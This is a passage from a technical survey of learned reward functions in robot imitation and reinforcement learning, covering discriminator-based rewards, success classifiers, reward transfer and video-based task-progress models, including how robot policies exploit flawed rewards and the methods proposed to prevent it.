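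Ablett and colleagues tested VPACE on 19 simulated tasks, with 200 examples for each main task and each simpler one. It consistently learned all the tasks with the simulated Panda arm, and its advantage was largest on the hardest ones, including Unstack-Stack and Insert. Without the penalty, performance on the Panda tasks got worse as training continued, but on the other simulated robots the penalty made no clear difference. An exploration bonus for visiting unfamiliar states did not help the single-task version, which suggests that practising relevant skills is more useful than seeking novelty.

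The results on a simulated five-fingered hand need careful reading because these tasks measured return rather than success. In the original versions, two policies earned high returns by exploiting the simulator. One hit a door handle without grasping it, and the other threw the hammer it was supposed to use. On a third task, moving a ball to a target, no method earned any return in 1.5 million steps. Ablett and colleagues therefore added versions with smaller, more realistic movements.

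VPACE also learned to open a drawer with a real Panda arm in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, including resets. Collecting the examples took less than a minute. The same method without scheduled practice or the value penalty solved neither task. Both tasks were simpler than stacking, because the gripper could move only along a line for the drawer and in a plane for the door, and a printed marker gave the position of each. The results show that practising simpler tasks can be fast enough for a real robot, but not whether it prevents hovering when a real arm has to stack blocks.

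The two studies come from the same laboratory. Ablett and colleagues also mention another method that combines scheduled practice with full demonstrations, SC-AIRL, which Xiang and colleagues published in 2024. Scheduled practice can work with different kinds of reward. In tests by Ablett and colleagues, a version of VPACE with a trained discriminator eventually performed about as well as the main version, although it usually took longer.

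Adding full demonstrations to the examples of finished tasks reduced VPACE's peak performance on the two hardest Panda tasks. Ablett and colleagues suspect *reward hacking*, in which a policy collects reward without doing what its designers intended. The demonstrations gave intermediate states the same positive reward as finished ones. If every demonstrated state earns 1 per step, an arm that lifts the blue block and holds it in the air until time runs out earns as much as the expert. Better exploration can't correct this, because finishing the stack earns no extra reward.

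## When the learned reward scores the wrong thing

If a reward scores holding the blue block in the air as highly as stacking it, a better search only finds the holding behaviour sooner. The same is true of any reward that scores something other than the task. Such errors are easy to make with camera images, because a discriminator can often tell the expert's images from the learner's by details unrelated to stacking.

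### Irrelevant details in camera images

Suppose an engineer records all the demonstrations in the morning and trains the robot in the afternoon. The discriminator can then distinguish the expert's images from the robot's by the light alone. Because the expert's data contain no afternoon images, an ideal discriminator gives D = 0 for every image the robot can produce, and the robot gets the same reward for a finished stack as for an empty tray.

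Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain why this problem gets worse as the robot improves. Early in training, the discriminator can use either the robot's behaviour or irrelevant details to separate the two sets of images. Once the robot behaves like the expert, the irrelevant details separate the images better, so the discriminator relies on them more. The reward therefore becomes uninformative just as the robot starts to succeed. The policy can do little to remove these details, because it doesn't control the lighting or where objects start.

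In one test, a simulated Sawyer arm had to lift a red block. The learner had 100 human demonstrations, and its input included two small camera images. Each attempt lasted 200 steps and earned 1 point for every step with the task solved. An improved version of GAIL scored about 165, but only about 30 when the workspace also contained a blue and a green block, although the task was the same. Behavioral cloning did about as well with the extra blocks as without them.

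The discriminator had memorised where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations. Żołna and colleagues confirmed this in two ways. First, they started the training attempts from block positions taken from the demonstrations, so that the positions no longer distinguished the robot from the expert, and GAIL did much better. Second, they recorded 25 more demonstrations that they didn't use in training. The discriminator's output approached 1 on the training demonstrations but fell below 0.5 on the new ones, so it classified a successful human expert as the learner. A comparison of the expert's and the robot's scores therefore needs demonstrations that the discriminator hasn't seen.

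Ordinary regularisation can't solve the problem. The discriminator has to locate the red block in order to give a useful reward, and the same ability lets it memorise the other two. Żołna and colleagues' method, TRAIL, instead uses images that contain irrelevant details but no task behaviour. The first ten frames of each attempt serve this purpose, since the arm has barely moved. The discriminator maximises

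G(expert, learner) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½] · G(expert's early frames, learner's early frames),

where G is GAIL's discriminator objective for the two sets of images in brackets. The factor 1[accuracy ≥ ½] is 1 if the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly, and 0 otherwise. Whenever the discriminator can tell the early frames apart, the second term therefore pushes it to unlearn whatever it used.

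With the two extra blocks, TRAIL scored about 180. It also worked when the gripper was light in one set of images and dark in the other, which simulated scratches and wear on a real robot. Images from a random policy worked about as well as early frames. Using 1 to 20 early frames gave good results, but performance gradually fell as the number increased, presumably because later frames begin to show the task.

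TRAIL also ends a training attempt early if the discriminator's score stays above the attempt's median for ten steps in a row. This keeps successful behaviour rare in the learner's data, so the discriminator can still use it to distinguish the expert from the learner. The improved GAIL in these comparisons used the same rule, which isolates the effect of the early frames.

TRAIL reached the expert's level on four tasks without deliberately added distractions: lifting a block, stacking blocks, stacking a banana and inserting a block. The improved GAIL did worse on all four and failed completely at insertion, standard GAIL failed, and cloning only partly solved lifting. Reinforcement learning with the true reward and the demonstrations in its replay buffer solved only lifting. The true reward was zero until the robot succeeded, so a reward that gives partial guidance can be more useful for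 training.

All of these results come from simulation. Early frames also can't expose a cue that appears only later. For example, if a person's hand trembles while lowering the block, the discriminator could still learn to reward trembling. An engineer who suspects such a cue has to find other images or recordings that isolate it.

### A correct ranking and a poor player

A discriminator can also pick out a relevant feature and still train a bad policy. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) uses Klask, a table-top game in which each player steers a peg with a magnet under the board and tries to hit a ball into the opponent's goal. The input is 12 numbers for the positions and velocities of the pegs and the ball, so there are no camera images to mislead the discriminator.

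Their GAIL policy played passively near the centre of the board. Playing against itself, it averaged 0.116 goals per episode and put its own peg in the goal 0.201 times per episode. The researchers then took transitions from the expert's data, changed only the distance between peg and ball, and recorded the discriminator's logit, log D − log(1 − D). The logit fell steadily as the distance grew, so the discriminator ranked every distance correctly. But the logit ranged only from 0.00 to 0.09, which corresponds to D between 0.50 and 0.52.

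A narrow reward range matters if something else changes the reward by more. The range alone is harmless, since multiplying a reward by 100 leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Action size is an obvious candidate here. The expert's speed commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second, while the GAIL policy could use up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of its steps, so the discriminator could have separated the two by action size alone. Sohm and colleagues point out this confound. They treat the sweep as a test of what the discriminator responds to, and explicitly not as an explanation of the poor play or as evidence of a basic flaw in GAIL. The scores also come from a single trained policy.

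Their sweep is still an easy check for an engineer to run. It shows whether the reward rises or falls as one feature changes, but the policy depends on the whole reward, including the effects of features the sweep held constant.

### Success classifiers

Many tasks are easier to photograph when finished than to demonstrate. An engineer can train a classifier on images of success and failure and use its output as the reward, but the reward then depends on which failures the images include. For example, a classifier trained only on stacked and scattered blocks has no data on the gripper holding a blue block in front of the green one, in line with the camera. If that image looks like a stack, the policy can collect the full reward without stacking the blocks.

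In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) call this exploiting the classifier. Their method, VICE, uses the policy's own attempts as the examples of failure. Training follows the same loop as GAIL, but with examples of the desired outcome instead of full demonstrations.

As soon as the policy produces a misleading image, that image becomes a negative example. Real successes become negative examples too, but this does less damage. The ideal discriminator's output, D, falls to 0 for an image that never appears among the examples of success. For a real success, D stays at 0.5 or above as long as such images make up no larger a share of the policy's data than of the examples. The two kinds of image must look different for this to work, so if the held block completely hides the gap, only another camera angle or sensor can help.

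VICE also changes what the policy maximises. It treats the classifier's output p as the probability that an event, such as "the blocks are stacked", occurs at a given step. Standard inverse reinforcement learning corresponds to an expert who triggers the event at every step, which is why it needs full demonstrations. For a task that only has to succeed once, the policy can instead maximise the probability that the event happens at least once. For a single attempt this is

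1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_H).

This removes the incentive to repeat a success, because a second success adds almost no reward. By contrast, a cleaning robot rewarded for every piece of dirt it picks up could earn more by emptying its bin on the floor and picking the dirt up again.

One weakness of the formula is that it treats the classifier's errors at different steps as independent. If the classifier wrongly gives a hovering arm a 5% chance of success at each of 100 steps, the formula gives the whole attempt a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, chance of success. Small errors in a position the arm can hold are therefore as harmful as one large error, and the method depends on the new negative examples to remove them. Fu and colleagues found in their continuous control tasks that VICE substantially outperformed reinforcement learning with a reward only for success.

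### Distribution shift in the reward

The learned reward can give wrong scores when images are misleading or when it has memorised block positions. Both errors occur in states for which it has too little data. Inverse reinforcement learning lets the policy practise in states that the demonstrations don't cover, but the reward has to extrapolate there, so distribution shift now affects the reward instead of the policy.

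Distribution shift can be more harmful with a learned reward than with a cloned policy. A clone reaches unfamiliar states by accident, while reinforcement learning searches for the states with the highest scores, including those that the reward overestimates most. Suppose that the reward for a finished stack is 1 and the true reward in every unfamiliar state is 0, but the learned reward has independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. Among 1,000 unfamiliar states, the highest score is about 0.97 on average. Among a million, it is about 1.46, so a more thorough search is likely to find an unfamiliar state that scores well above finishing the task, and a policy that maximizes the learned reward would go there instead.

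A learned reward can have a low average error on recorded data and still produce a policy that fails at the task. Suppose the learned reward is exact except when the arm presses the blue block against the wall of the tray, where it gives 2 instead of 0. If this happens in one recorded step out of 1,000, the average error is only 0.002. But a policy that stays there gets almost 2 per step under the learned reward and never stacks anything. The linear bound on the performance gap doesn't rule this out, because it depends on the largest error on any state-action pair, which is 2 here. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) point out that some environments amplify small disagreements between the learned and the true reward, so nobody can bound the loss without knowing where the robot will work.

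A reward can also fail by being too low everywhere the expert didn't go. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained maximum-entropy rewards on four demonstrations of a point moving to the centre of a plane. A good reward for this task would rise towards the centre from every direction. The learned rewards were high only near the demonstrated paths, so a policy that started elsewhere got little guidance.

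BC-IRL judges a reward by the policy it produces. The algorithm first updates the policy under the current reward R_ψ. It then changes the reward's parameters ψ to reduce

E[ ‖π_θ(ψ)(s) − a‖² ],

the cloning loss of the updated policy on the demonstrations. The policy's parameters θ depend on ψ because the policy was just trained on that reward. Reinforcement learning still trains the policy, and the cloning loss affects it only through the reward. To help a policy that explores, the reward has to be informative in the states it explores. In difficult tests with new starting points and goals, Szot and colleagues report more than twice the success rate of earlier methods. The calculation needs a policy update that one can differentiate with respect to the reward, which rules out algorithms that learn only through value estimates.

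Errors in a learned reward matter less if the reward keeps being retrained. GAIL and VICE retrain it on the policy's latest attempts, so an overestimated state loses its high score once the policy has visited it often enough. A frozen reward doesn't get this correction, so a policy that finds an overestimated state can stay there indefinitely. But retraining adapts the reward to the policy being trained, so good behaviour during training doesn't show that the reward describes the task.

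### Training a new policy on a saved reward

The direct test of a learned reward is to freeze it, discard the policy trained with it, and train a new policy from random weights. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) did this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using rewards learned from comparisons rather than demonstrations. A program with access to the true reward compared pairs of short recordings of behavior and tended to prefer the one with the higher total reward. The researchers fitted the learned reward to these preferences while using it to train a first policy, which supplied new recordings.

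One experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, varied the first policy's training from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. Each setting yielded ten learned rewards, and each reward was used to train five new policies. Longer training improved the first policy but lowered the true reward that the new policies earned, so choosing a learned reward by the first policy's performance alone would have selected the worst one.

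McKinney and colleagues suspect that the recordings explain this. After 8 million steps, nearly all of them showed fast running, so the reward was learned from few examples of the clumsy movements in between, which are the ones a beginner needs guidance on. In a small grid world, longer training of the first policy did not hurt the new ones, so the effect isn't universal.

Another of their experiments shows overestimated states directly. A wall with a narrow gap divides a 20-by-20 grid, and the true reward favours staying in the inner half. The first policy mostly stayed there, so there was almost no data from the outer half. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the first, but nearly as many did much worse and earned almost nothing. The network had assigned high rewards to cells in the outer half, and these policies went there.

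When the researchers averaged five reward networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first. Averaging helps because the networks tend to make their errors in different cells. In the example with normally distributed errors, averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to 0.13, and the highest score among a million unfamiliar states drops from 1.46 to about 0.65. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because networks trained on the same data share some errors.

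Rewards learned from demonstrations don't necessarily fail in the same way. McKinney and colleagues cite f-IRL, an inverse reinforcement learning method whose saved rewards trained new policies to the expert's level. Their own tasks had simple true rewards, and they don't claim that the same remedies would work on a larger scale.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeats the test with rewards that feedback had corrected. New policies came close to the best possible performance in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when the new policy trained for many more steps than the researchers had used while repairing the reward. The paper therefore recommends training for the same number of steps. This limit leaves the remaining errors in the reward but ends training before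 the policy learns to exploit them.

### Two rewards that agree until something changes

Even a reward with no errors on any reachable state can be the wrong one to reuse. For any function Φ of the state, adding the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward doesn't change which policies are optimal, so demonstrations can't determine this term. The term is harmless as long as the robot works in the environment of the demonstrations, but it can become harmful in a different one, as the following example shows.

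A robot starts in state s₀ and pushes a block either right into a marked zone or left into an unmarked one. The block stays there for one more step, which earns a reward of 1 in the marked zone and 0 in the unmarked one. Let γ be 1, and let Φ be 3 for the marked zone and 0 everywhere else, including after the episode ends. The shaped reward is then 3 for pushing right, 0 for pushing left, 1 − 3 = −2 for the step in the marked zone, and 0 for the step in the unmarked one.

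An engineer saves these four numbers as a table of states and actions. Later, someone reverses the motor's wiring, so each command pushes the block the other way.

| Environment | Command | Where the block ends up | True return | Return under the saved reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Right | Marked zone | 1 | 1 |
| Original | Left | Unmarked zone | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed | Right | Unmarked zone | 0 | 3 |
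| Reversed | Left | Marked zone | 1 | −2 |

The two rewards agree perfectly in the original environment, but in the reversed one the saved reward favours the wrong command by a wide margin, because the 3 for pushing right was a reward for reaching the marked zone. If the engineer had saved the formula and calculated Φ(s′) from the state the block actually reaches, the shaping terms would have cancelled again. AIRL's separate network for the shaping term is meant to avoid this problem.

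A successful test in one new environment is also weak evidence that a learned reward is correct. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward fitted to an expert's transitions in a small image-based grid world. When a second goal appeared in the grid, the learned reward was far from the true one, yet policies trained on the two rewards earned almost the same return. The paper calls this luck and describes another environment in which the same learned reward would lead to a true return of zero.

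### Demonstrations in several environments

One way to remove the ambiguity is to watch the expert in environments that respond differently to the same actions. If the expert in the example pushes left after the wiring has changed, the saved reward can't be right. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues note in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that two sufficiently different environments can be enough in theory. Because demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect, they study which environment to use next.

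The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment, it calculates how much a particular change in the weights would alter the expert's behaviour. If a change wouldn't affect the behaviour, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal it. This happens with reward shaping, and also with rewards for states that the expert can't reach. The algorithm first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the weights, then picks the environment that would reveal most about the weights that are still uncertain.

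With n rounds of m demonstrations each, the loss in an environment P is at most of order

d*·d_U/(nm) + B² · g(P),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent directions that the available environments can reveal, d* is a related measure that also accounts for noise, and B limits the size of the weights. The first term shrinks with more demonstrations. The second does not, because g(P) measures how much the best behaviour in P depends on directions that none of the training environments reveals. For the reversed motor, a thousand further demonstrations with the original wiring would leave it unchanged.

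Villin and colleagues tested this on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations. The table shows each method's loss, multiplied by 100, in the worst of 1,000 new environments. In the "evenly different" sets, every pair of training environments differed by a similar, large amount. The "mixed" sets contained both similar and very different environments.

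| Method | Evenly different | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, most informative environment each time | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Learned reward, all environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Learned reward, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| GAIL's reward, one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

A reward inferred in a single environment transferred worse than a policy cloned there, which contradicts the usual claim that rewards are more portable than policies. The inferred reward transferred better only when the demonstrations came from several environments. GAIL's poor result fits the earlier argument that its discriminator isn't a reusable reward. The result in the top row also omits the initial cycle through all environments, a theoretical requirement that turned out to be unnecessarily cautious.

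In a set of 100 random mazes, the most informative choices often included mazes with no route to any goal. In those mazes, the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally good. Most people who record demonstrations would not think to include such a maze. All the experiments used small environments that a computer can solve exactly, and it is still unknown whether the method works for a robot arm with a neural-network reward.

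### Imperfect demonstrators

The methods described so far infer the reward by assuming that the expert acts well, or at least errs in a known way. A person unfamiliar with a joystick may repeatedly steer the gripper past the block, and an algorithm that assumes competence may treat the detour as part of the goal.

Hong and colleagues asked how accurate the assumed model of the demonstrator has to be. They showed that for any task with continuous actions and any set of recordings, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, yet the squared error of the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible value. This worst case is unlikely to occur by chance, because it is constructed by changing the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions.

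They also prove a more useful result. It requires that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter increases must not become attractive again later. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

(2/c) · average KL divergence between the demonstrator and the model.

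Halving the error in the model therefore halves the bound. In grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward. The same was true with recordings from people. The analysis assumes that perfect knowledge of the demonstrator would determine the reward, so it leaves out the ambiguity from shaping.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid a detailed model. For each demonstrator k, the engineer states only how far from optimal that person might be, as a number ε_k. A reward r remains possible if

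(best achievable return under r) − (return of demonstrator k under r) ≤ ε_k

for every demonstrator. Each new person adds a condition, so the set of possible rewards can only shrink. None of them has to be good at the whole task. If one person grasps well and another places blocks well, the conditions together can rule out rewards that either set of recordings would allow.

They tested this in a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They measured how far the truly best policy scored below the optimum under the learned reward, where 0 is ideal. With their method, this gap fell from 0.389 to 0.043 as the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20. The gap barely changed for a maximum-entropy method, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever people do often, including their common mistakes.

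A reward that is the same everywhere would also score a perfect 0 on this measure and satisfy every condition. To avoid choosing such a reward, Kim and colleagues pick the possible reward that best separates the demonstrators from a deliberately poor policy, such as random movement. The method also depends on accurate values of ε_k. If an engineer overrates a demonstrator and sets ε_k too low, the conditions can exclude the true reward. When nobody knows the right values, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with high ones and lowering them while checking the results on separate data.

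## Rewards that score task progress from video

In a video of a successful demonstration, later frames usually show the task closer to completion. Several research groups use this to train a network that estimates, from camera images and a written instruction, what fraction of a task is complete. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to raise the estimate. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes such progress models as closely related to inverse reinforcement learning but different in purpose. A progress model scores the state of the task instead of explaining the expert's behaviour, so a robot can score well without moving as the expert did. The estimates must still be accurate for attempts unlike any in the training videos, so progress models face the same distribution shift as other learned rewards.

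### Training a progress model

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, use elapsed time as the training target. Frame t of a demonstration with T frames gets the value t/T, so frame 30 of 120 counts as 25% complete and nobody has to label anything. The model R receives the instruction z and all the frames o₁ to o_t seen so far. Training minimises

Σ_t ( R(o₁…o_t, z) − t/T )² + Σ_t R(o′₁…o′_t, z)²,

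where o′ is a video of some other task. The second sum pushes the estimate towards zero when the video doesn't match the instruction. Without it, the model could ignore the instruction altogether.

Elapsed time is a rough substitute for progress. If the person pauses halfway through a demonstration, the progress target keeps rising. If one person takes twice as long as another to grasp the block, the same grasp gets two different values.

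Two frozen pretrained networks turn each image and the instruction into vectors, and a small trainable network combines them. The model needs some information about the order of the frames to distinguish pushing from pulling. But if every frame carried its position in the video, the model could estimate progress by counting frames without using the images. Zhang and colleagues therefore mark the position of only the first frame.

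ReWiND trains its progress model on 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own workspace, with about five demonstrations each, and on about 356,000 recordings from the public Open-X collection. A language model writes five to ten extra versions of each workspace instruction. ReWiND first trains the policy on the workspace demonstrations, scored by the progress model. For a new task, the robot then practises with only an instruction and the estimated progress, while a person signals whether each attempt succeeded. The progress model can't provide this signal because the range of its estimates varies between unfamiliar tasks, so no single threshold marks success.

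### Turning progress into a reward

If the reward at every step is the estimated progress, leaving a task unfinished can earn more than finishing it. An arm that hovers for 100 steps at an estimated progress of 0.6 earns 60. An arm that finishes in 40 steps of steady progress earns 1/40 + 2/40 + … + 40/40 = 20.5, if the attempt ends there. GAIL's always-positive reward has the same bias towards long attempts. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are 38.0 and 15.9, so hovering still earns more. If the attempt continued for 60 more steps with the task complete, the second arm would earn 80.5 without discounting.

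ReWiND adds a success bonus, which must exceed 39.5 in this example to make finishing worthwhile. In *RoboLongR*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) also use the progress level as the reward, but without a bonus. Each attempt ends at success or after at most 500 steps. They acknowledge that this reward can favour prolonged, unfinished attempts.

Rewarding the change in progress, p_t − p_(t−1), removes the incentive to wait. Reaching a progress of 0.6 earns a total reward of 0.6, staying there adds nothing, and finishing brings the total to 1. Repeatedly lifting and dropping a block also earns nothing, because each drop subtracts the reward that the lift added.

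Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, add γp(s′) − p(s) to a reward for success, where p is the estimated progress. Adding this shaping term leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so even a poor estimate of progress shouldn't change which behaviour is best, although it can slow the search for it. This protection depends on the separate reward for success. If changes in progress are the only reward, the undiscounted return is the final estimate minus the first, so a failure that the model scores as 1 gets the same return as a success.

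Xu and colleagues point out a problem with rewarding changes in the progress score. An arm that lifts an object and drops it on the last step gets almost the same return as one that never grasped it, so the learner gets little credit for learning to lift. Their system divides the progress scale into levels and preserves credit for the levels an attempt has reached.

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 whenever estimated progress reaches a new high and 0 otherwise. The table compares the three rules without discounting. The hovering column excludes any reward the arm received before reaching 0.6.

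| Reward at each step | Hovering at 0.6 for 100 steps | Finishing in 40 steady steps | Rising steadily to 0.8 in 32 steps, then falling to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress level | 60 | 20.5 | 13.2 |
| Change in progress | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 for each new high | 0 | 40 | 32 |

When the reward is given only for new highs in the progress score, a robot arm that lifts an object and then drops it keeps the reward for the lift and can't earn it again in the same attempt. But each new high earns 1 however large the increase is, so an arm that takes a valid shortcut can earn less than one that goes through every stage of the demonstration.

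### Matching frames in the wrong order

A reward can also come from comparing the robot's video with a demonstration. Optimal transport pairs the frames of the two videos so that the total dissimilarity is as small as possible, and each robot frame then loses reward according to how much it differs from its partners. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that this method ignores the order of the frames. Suppose the demonstration stays in position A for two frames and then moves to B. A robot that goes from A to B and back to A produces the same three images, so it gets a perfect score even though it has undone the last step.

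Their method, TemporalOT, allows robot frame i to match only demonstration frames i − k to i + k. It also compares short runs of frames instead of single images to make the matches less noisy. Detecting small changes of order requires a narrow window. Even with k = 1, the A–B–A video would still match perfectly if single images were compared, because each of its last two frames can match the demonstration frame at the other's position. But a very narrow window gives the robot little guidance when it is ahead of or behind the demonstration. Medium windows worked best in their tests.

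TemporalOT succeeded in 61.1% of attempts on average across nine tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 35.9% for the best earlier optimal-transport method and 20.8% for reinforcement learning with a reward only for success. The tests used two demonstration videos per task and five training runs, and an attempt counted as a success only if the task was solved at the last step. TemporalOT did worse than the earlier method on a pushing task (8.4% against 17.2%) and worse than the success-only reward on locking a door (33.4% against 86.2%).

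TemporalOT assumes that the robot moves at about the demonstrator's speed. When the researchers sped up the basketball demonstration by dropping frames, the success rate fell from 94.4% to 91.8% at double speed, 77.2% at triple and 43.8% at quadruple. Even when frames are compared in the correct order, the comparison can miss the relevant object. In a task that required putting a brown block in a hole, the arm copied the demonstrated movement without picking up the block, much like the arm that hovered instead of stacking. The block was close in colour to the table, so the image network probably represented it poorly.

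### Making failures out of successful videos

A progress model trained only on successful videos has no training examples of progress falling. If a robot grips a cup and then drops it, the model's progress estimate may keep rising. Recording many failures would help, but that takes extra work, and older datasets often contain none.

ReWiND creates artificial failures by playing part of a demonstration backwards. During training, it picks a random frame i, keeps the video up to that point, and then adds preceding frames in reverse order. The progress target for the t-th reversed frame is (i − t)/T, where T is the number of frames in the original video. In a 100-frame video cut at frame 60 and rewound by 20 frames, the target rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40. If the cut comes just after the robot has gripped a cup, the reversed part looks like the robot letting go and moving away.

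Wang and colleagues object that reversed videos can be physically implausible and may not resemble real mistakes and recoveries. For example, a reversed grasp always returns the cup to where it stood, whereas a dropped cup may roll away. Zhang and colleagues argue that implausible sequences do no harm because the robot will never produce them, but the model still lacks examples of the mistakes that robots do make.

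Real failures are also hard to label. *TaRL* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applies ReWiND's method to touch sensors and adds failed attempts with a target of zero in every frame. RoboLongR does something similar during practice. If three attempts in a row at the same task fail although the estimated progress of each rose above 0.65, training pushes the estimates for all three towards zero. Both rules also lower the score of the parts that went well, such as a correct grasp before the arm dropped the block.

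### Withholding uncertain rewards

RARM gives no reward when it can't determine how far the robot has progressed, instead of learning from failures. Yang and colleagues train it on ordinary videos to judge whether two five-frame clips show the same stage of a movement. Clips played backwards count as mismatches, so the model must use the direction of motion as well as the objects.

For each new task, the engineer supplies one successful demonstration.

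1. RARM cuts the demonstration into overlapping clips and gives each a progress value from its position in the video.
2. During practice, it compares the robot's latest clip with every clip of the demonstration and finds the best match.
3. If the match score is above a threshold and the matching clip lies beyond the highest progress so far, the robot earns 1. The threshold comes from comparing the demonstration's clips with one another.
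4. Otherwise the estimate stays where it was and the robot earns nothing.

A clip can match any part of the demonstration, so the robot can pause or move more slowly without losing credit, unlike in TemporalOT. Yang and colleagues observed that failed attempts often have no confident match, rather than a clear match with an earlier stage. A rule that detects failure only when estimated progress falls would miss such failures.

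In one example, each model scored a successful and a failed attempt at folding clothes, and earned reward whenever its progress score reached a new high. RARM gave the failed attempt half as much reward as the successful one, while four other models gave it between 82% and 97% as much. Without the confidence threshold, RARM gave the failed attempt about 1.9 times as much reward as the successful one. This single pair of videos shows how large the effect can be, but not how often it occurs.

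A single demonstration also limits what RARM can recognise. It doesn't cover different ways of solving the task, and a task with repeated stages produces similar clips at several levels of progress. Yang and colleagues add that a camera may not show whether a grasp is stable. Wu and colleagues address this last problem with a touch-based reward, which in their tests raised success at picking up a real cube from 37% to 97%, and at threading a simulated nut from 34% to 56%.

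### Labels for mistakes and subtasks

Wang and colleagues recorded real mistakes for their dataset, ReSTEP, which contains 3,156 robot recordings of two tasks, turning parcels so that the label shows and scanning medicine bottles. Annotations mark the stages of each task and the frames that show a mistake, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. The progress target rises within each stage, falls during a mistake and then rises again towards the end of the stage.

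The progress target can't fall faster than it was rising before the mistake. Suppose it was rising by 0.01 per frame and had reached 0.50. A 20-frame mistake lowers it to 0.30, but if the robot drops an object and the drop takes two frames, the target falls only to 0.48, even if the robot has to repeat the whole grasp. None of the recordings ends in failure, and only the 263 that contain a mistake can teach a model how recovery looks.

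The accompanying model, REMORA, keeps a memory of earlier images and predicts a probability for each of 201 progress values. If two stages look alike and an image could fit either 0.2 or 0.8, REMORA chooses the likely value closest to its previous estimate. An average would give 0.5, which fits neither stage. On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contained mistakes, REMORA's estimates had an average error of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 6.0 when taking the median of the same predictions. SARM, an earlier progress model trained on the same targets, had an error of 3.5 points and ordered the frames slightly more accurately than REMORA.

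Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, divide the task into subtasks, so that a failure in one doesn't erase the credit for the others. The engineer provides a written list of K subtasks. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, picks the unfinished subtask and estimates its progress p. If k subtasks come before it, overall progress is

P = (k + p) / K.

In one task, a robot assembles a model aeroplane in nine steps. With six steps complete and the seventh half done, P is 6.5/9, or 0.72. If the robot drops the screw it was inserting, p falls to zero at once and P falls to 6/9, or 0.67. The robot keeps its credit for attaching the wing, which is sensible only as long as the wing stays on, because the formula assumes that earlier steps remain complete.

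Choosing the wrong subtask could distort the estimate badly, so training also includes wrong choices. The target is 0 for a subtask that comes too late in the list and 1 for one that is already complete. If the model chooses the eighth step while the seventh is half done, the target of 0 gives P = 7/9, which is only half a step too high.

People mark where each subtask ends and which stretches of video show poor or failed execution, and a fixed rule converts the marks into progress values. In a study with 12 annotators, marking took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, while entering progress values directly took 2.6 minutes. After training on 200 mostly short tasks, Grana had a root-mean-square error of 0.180 on 50 new tasks, compared with 0.227 for the next-best model.

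### Keeping subtasks in order

Storing an object in a drawer means opening the drawer, putting the object in and closing the drawer. If a robot skips the middle step, the final image still looks like success. Training on rewound videos doesn't teach a model to detect this failure, because each movement the robot makes goes in the right direction. The model has to keep track of whether the object went in.

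Chen and colleagues give RoboLongR a memory of earlier frames and train it on demonstrations with two stages swapped, for example closing a drawer before placing the object inside. The training target is unchanged until the first misplaced stage and zero from then on. This can penalise correct behaviour when the stages have more than one valid order, as in setting a table, where any plate can come first. It can also penalise a robot that closes the drawer too early and then reopens it to correct the mistake.

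To test the estimates, the researchers compared 180 correct demonstrations with versions that had stages swapped. RoboLongR gave the correct version a higher average score in 90% of pairs, while ReWiND did so in 55%, little better than guessing. On the correct demonstrations, ReWiND's estimates were slightly more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.021 against RoboLongR's 0.023. A test using only successful videos would therefore have favoured ReWiND, even though it barely responds to missing steps.

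### Accurate estimates and successful policies

Chen and colleagues tested whether better progress estimates train better policies, using 18 long simulated tasks with 20 demonstrations and 150 test attempts each. Policies trained by cloning alone succeeded in 7.8% of attempts. Further training raised this to 22.6% with ReWiND's reward and 31.8% with RoboLongR's. RoboLongR's lead over ReWiND was 14.2 percentage points on tasks with a strict order and 4.2 on tasks with a flexible order. One would expect this difference if order matters, but the two groups of tasks also differ in other ways. Without the swapped stages, RoboLongR's success rate fell to 24.3%. Part of its lead may also come from correcting the reward during practice, which ReWiND's version did not do. Without that correction, RoboLongR succeeded in 28.4% of attempts.

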